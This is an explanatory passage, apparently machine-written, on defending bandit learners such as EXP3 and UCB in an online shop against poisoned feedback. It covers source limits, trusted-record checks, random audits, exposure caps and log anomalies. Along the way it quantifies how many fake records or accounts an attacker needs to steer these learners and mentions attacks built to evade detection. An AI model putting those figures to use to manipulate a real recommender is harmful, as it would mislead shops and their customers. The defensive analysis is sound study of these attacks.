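Suppose the shop learns from at most ten visits per customer account. A kettle manufacturer then needs enough fake accounts to supply the share of visits that steering requires. If the fake visits come at random times, that share must exceed Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the true gap between the products' average losses. In the earlier example, Δ was 0.5, so the threshold was one third.

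| True gap between the products | Share of visits the manufacturer needs | Fake accounts needed for a million visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33,300 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 990 |

The limit assumes the shop can tell one source from another. It does nothing against someone who can change the shop's records, and little against a seller who pays real people. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. Each of those reviewers would look like a separate, genuine customer.

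The shop also loses feedback from its most frequent visitors. It should decide whether a visit counts before it draws a product, because discarding reports after seeing the product or the loss would bias EXP3's estimates. The regret bound then covers only the visits that count.

No one seems to have tested a source limit on EXP3. For UCB, which assumes fixed distributions, the limit would have to be far stricter. Suppose the pre-launch records establish that the kettle's average reward is 0.5 and contain only one toaster sale. By Zeng and colleagues' formula, about 125 fake toaster records are then enough to steer UCB for a million rounds, and thirteen accounts could supply them. They also describe 2025 work in which the attacker can add fake records only at certain times and with limited frequency. The number needed was still of order K log T, so slowing the arrival of fake records doesn't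 by itself protect such a learner.

### Checking reports against a trusted record

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can request the true reward of the arm it has just chosen, through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker sees each draw and can falsify every report that the learner doesn't check. The paper's learners are designed only for stochastic bandits.

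The simplest of these learners, Secure-ETC, explores the arms and checks every result until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. It then chooses that arm in every remaining round and ignores further reports, so later tampering has no effect. With two products, it needs on the order of (log T)/Δ² checks on average. Leaving out constants, this is about 55 checks for a million visitors and a gap of 0.5, about 1,400 for a gap of 0.1, and 138,000 for a gap of 0.01. Its regret is of order (log T)/Δ, the same as without an attacker.

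Secure-ETC has a small chance of still exploring when the last visitor arrives. A second learner, Secure-UCB, avoids this by alternating between exploring and choosing the best arm so far, and it needs the same order of checks. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no learner can keep logarithmic regret with fewer than order log T checks. In the proof, the attacker reports a reward of 0 for every arm, so unchecked reports contain no information.

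A shop usually doesn't know the gap between its products when it decides how many visits to check. If it can check only N visits and the attacker can falsify the rest, its regret can be at least of order T√(K/N), because N checks can't reliably separate products whose gap is about √(K/N). To restore regret of order √(KT), the shop would have to check a constant share of all visits.

This lower bound also applies to learners for adversarial bandits, since fixed distributions are a special case of arbitrary losses. A small change to EXP3 nearly reaches it. The shop checks each visit with probability r, independently of the product and the loss, and ignores all unchecked reports. For a checked visit, it divides the true loss by r as well as by the product's probability. The estimates are still correct on average, but the second term of EXP3's regret bound becomes ηTK/(2r). With the best η, the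 bound on true regret is

√(2TK ln K/r).

This extension of the standard proof doesn't require fixed distributions or a limit on the tampering, as long as the attacker can't alter the trusted record. The last column of the table assumes that the kettle's true loss is always 0.5 higher than the toaster's.

| Visits checked, out of a million | Bound on true regret | Most visitors who can see a kettle, on average |
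|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,270 | 10,500 |
| 10,000 | 16,650 | 33,300 |
| 1,000 | 52,650 | 105,300 |
| 100 | 166,500 | 333,000 |

This defense slows learning even when nobody attacks, because the shop throws away most of its data. If each check counts as one unit of loss, the shop does best with about 8,850 checks, which keeps the sum of checks and regret to at most about 26,500. Rangi and colleagues prove that this sum can't grow more slowly than order T^(2/3).

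Their third learner, Secure-BARBAR, also uses unchecked reports. It checks the first results for each arm, then keeps the arm's reported average within a set distance of the checked average. With 5,000 checks per arm and a 1 per cent chance of error, this distance is about 0.023 plus a sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap. The proof covers only attackers who act before the draw, and the early checks help only if the distributions stay fixed.

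### Auditing a random sample

A shop can also keep learning from every report and use checks only to detect tampering. In Ma and Zhou's simulation with the clicked kettle, the attacker altered 14,500 of a million reports. If the shop checks 1 visit in 10,000 at random, the chance that all 100 checks miss the tampering is 0.9855^100, or about 23 per cent. If it checks 1 in 1,000, the chance is less than one in two million.

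Such an audit requires access to the true loss, so rereading a database that the attacker has changed won't reveal the change. A shop can confirm a sale from its payment processor's records, but it may have no independent record of a click. Even accurate click records will include clicks by bots, so the shop also has to check whether the visitor was genuine.

The figure of 14,500 probably overstates how well random audits work, because an attacker can steer a properly tuned EXP3 with far fewer false reports. The table shows the chance that random audits miss every false report.

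| Learner | Altered reports | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated learner | 14,500 | 23% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Tuned EXP3 (estimate) | 1,700 | 84% | 18% | almost 0 |
| UCB (upper limit) | 340 | 97% | 71% | 3% |

The timing of the false reports makes this worse. Tuned EXP3 soon shows toasters less often, so about 90 per cent of the 1,700 false reports it receives would come in the first 6,300 visits. An audit of 1 visit in 1,000 would check only about six of those visits.

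The shop can do much better by sampling each product separately. In the simulated attack, 98.5 per cent of random checks fall on kettles, whose reports are genuine, while a single check of a toaster exposes the attack. If only 5 per cent of visitors would have bought a toaster, most toaster reports are true even under attack. Fifty toaster checks then miss every false report about 8 per cent of the time, and a hundred checks do so 0.6 per cent of the time. The shop should choose which visits to check after the reports have arrived, since an attacker who knew the choice in advance could leave those reports alone.

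Sales totals by product are even easier to compare. In the simulated attack, the payment processor's records would show 14,500 toaster sales and the learner's log would show none. The overall totals are less revealing, because the total reported loss of 507,250 is only 3 per cent above the true loss.

Some reports are wrong even without an attack. If the ordinary error rate is one in a thousand, a shop that checks 1,000 random reports will find about one mismatch without an attack and about fifteen under the simulated attack. A shop that knows its usual error rate can tell the two cases apart.

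An attack that promotes the ignored kettle is easier to catch, because the attacker has to lower nearly every kettle's loss as well as raise every toaster's. Even if the attacker lowers the kettle losses by recording only an occasional false sale, the attack alters about 114,000 reports, and 100 random checks almost always find at least one of them.

This kind of audit compares the reported loss with the true loss for the same visit, so it works whether or not the losses follow a fixed distribution.

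### Slowing or smoothing the learner's response

With a smaller learning rate, an attacker must change EXP3's feedback by a larger total amount to steer it, but that amount still grows sublinearly, and EXP3's regret increases. The later version of Zuo's paper describes two other ways to make a learner respond less strongly to feedback, both for stochastic bandits with rewards between 0 and 1.

The smoothed myopic response gives a small fixed probability ρ to every arm except the one with the best average so far, which gets the rest. The quantal response gives each arm a probability that rises smoothly with the ratio of its average to the best average, so two arms with equal averages get equal probabilities.

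Zuo proves that if the total tampering is sublinear, both learners earn at least a share 1 − ε of what the best arm would have earned, minus a sublinear amount. The learners need no estimate of the tampering, but the result holds only for sufficiently large T. Zuo calls this share a competitive ratio and uses it because no learner can guarantee sublinear true regret against every attacker who sees the draw and has a sublinear budget.

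The learner is protected because it keeps sampling every arm. If the shop shows toasters to at least a share ρ of its T visitors, false reports totaling C can shift the toaster's average by at most about C/(ρT), which tends to zero when C is sublinear in T.

To keep at least 90 per cent of the reward with two products, Zuo's rule sets ρ = ε/K = 0.05. A manufacturer promoting a kettle that gets some clicks then has to falsify about 25,000 of the 50,000 toaster results to keep the toaster's average below the kettle's. Without an attack, the shop still shows kettles to 5 per cent of its visitors forever and loses 25,000 in reward, compared with EXP3's bound of 1,665. With a hundred million visitors, both the number of falsified results and the lost reward rise to 2.5 million, whereas the simple attack on tuned EXP3 would falsify at most 33,300 results.

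A minimum probability has a similar effect on EXP3, although Zuo doesn't consider this case. Suppose the attacker leaves the kettle's losses unchanged. For EXP3 to keep favoring kettles, the losses the attacker would report for toasters have to average at least about 0.5 over all visits. The attacker alters a toaster's loss when the shop shows one, which happens with probability at least ρ on each visit, so the attack cost is at least about 0.5ρT. This grows linearly with T, but so does the regret without an attack.

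Zuo tested both methods over 100,000 rounds with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker changed each success of the better arm to a failure until it had used up a budget of 1,000. Learners that explored more recovered sooner but earned less in the long run. With ρ = 0.05, recovery takes roughly 67,000 rounds, because the better arm must be shown about 3,300 times before its average passes 0.2. Recovery would take longer with lower values of ρ.

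### Setting a corruption budget

Learners such as ExpRb and the widened version of successive elimination need an upper limit Φ on the total amount by which an attacker changes the losses, and their guarantees fail if the attacker exceeds it. Random checks of reports can help the shop choose Φ. If 1,000 checks find no false report, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 reports in 1,000 are false. A million reports would then include at most about 3,000 false ones, and each can change the loss by at most 1, so the shop could set Φ to 3,000.

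Ignoring constants, ExpRb's regret bound would then be about 84,000. With 10,000 clean checks, Φ falls to 300 and the bound to about 9,500. For the same number of checks, the version of EXP3 that learns only from checked visits has a higher bound of 16,650, but it requires no assumption about the unchecked reports. A budget based on an audit is valid only if future tampering is no worse than past tampering, and an attacker who starts after the audit can violate that condition.

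### Capping how often the learner chooses one arm

The shop can also cap each product's share, for example by never showing any product with a probability above 80 per cent. The cap holds however much the attacker falsifies, so steering in the formal sense is impossible, but the attacker can still push the target up to the cap. In the clicked-kettle example, up to 800,000 of a million visitors would then see a kettle, and the true regret would be about 400,000 instead of nearly 500,000.

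In an honest shop, the cap reduces clicks by at least the gap in click-through rates multiplied by the number of visitors who have to see the worse product. This comes to 100,000 clicks for a gap of 0.5, 2,000 for a gap of 0.01 and none if the products are equally good. The cap therefore loses the fewest clicks when the gap is small, which is also when a bound on true regret gives the least protection. For the two products with equal click-through rates in Ma and Zhou's example, a cap of 60 per cent would prevent the manufacturer from taking nearly all the exposure, without reducing the shop's clicks.

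Nobody seems to have published a test of an exposure cap on EXP3. The closest evidence is Zuo's smoothed myopic response, which caps the favored arm at 1 − (K − 1)ρ as a side effect. The cap is 95 per cent in the two-product example and 91 per cent with ten products and the same target ratio.

The shop should apply the cap to the probabilities before the draw and divide by the capped probability when it estimates the loss. If it replaced some kettles with toasters after the draw but divided by the original probabilities, its estimates would be biased. The cap should also cover all of a manufacturer's products together, or the manufacturer could list the same kettle several times to get around it.

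### What an attack leaves in the logs

Ma and Zhou's simple attack leaves an obvious pattern: every arm except the target shows the maximum loss whenever the learner chooses it. If 5 per cent of visitors shown a toaster normally buy it, 100 showings in a row without a sale would happen by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time, and 1,700 would practically never happen. The losses for the kettle, the target arm, look normal because the attack doesn't change them.

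The general attack leaves a second sign. It caps the kettle's reported loss, so the highest losses reported for the kettle follow a smooth curve towards 1.

Neither test catches every attack. The false losses only have to make the target look better on average, so they can vary the way genuine losses do. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack on a different kind of learner. That attack is designed to balance its effect against the risk of detection through unusual values or sudden changes over time. A log without anomalies is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

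The shop can't detect an attack by monitoring the learner's regret, because it can estimate that regret only from the reports. In the simulation with the clicked kettle, the observed regret was about the same with and without an attack, so a dashboard that tracked it would show nothing unusual while the shop lost nearly half a million.

If each product's losses follow a fixed distribution, the shop can compare recent results with earlier ones and treat a lasting change as a warning. EXP3 is designed for settings where such changes are normal. Tampering, a rival's sale or a picture that no longer loads could each cause a sudden run of unsold toasters, and the shop can't tell which from the reported losses alone. It also has to check stock levels, competitors' prices and the page itself. If the attack began with the first visitor, the shop has no untampered results to compare with.

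Records from before launch need a separate check, and a test for impossible values would miss fake records like those in the attack by Zeng and colleagues. That attack can promote the target as well as suppress its rivals, so an unusually good product can be as much a warning sign as unusually bad ones. The shop can compare each product's average before launch with its average from live visits. This requires showing every product to a few randomly chosen visitors, because a steered UCB learner may never show the rivals after launch.
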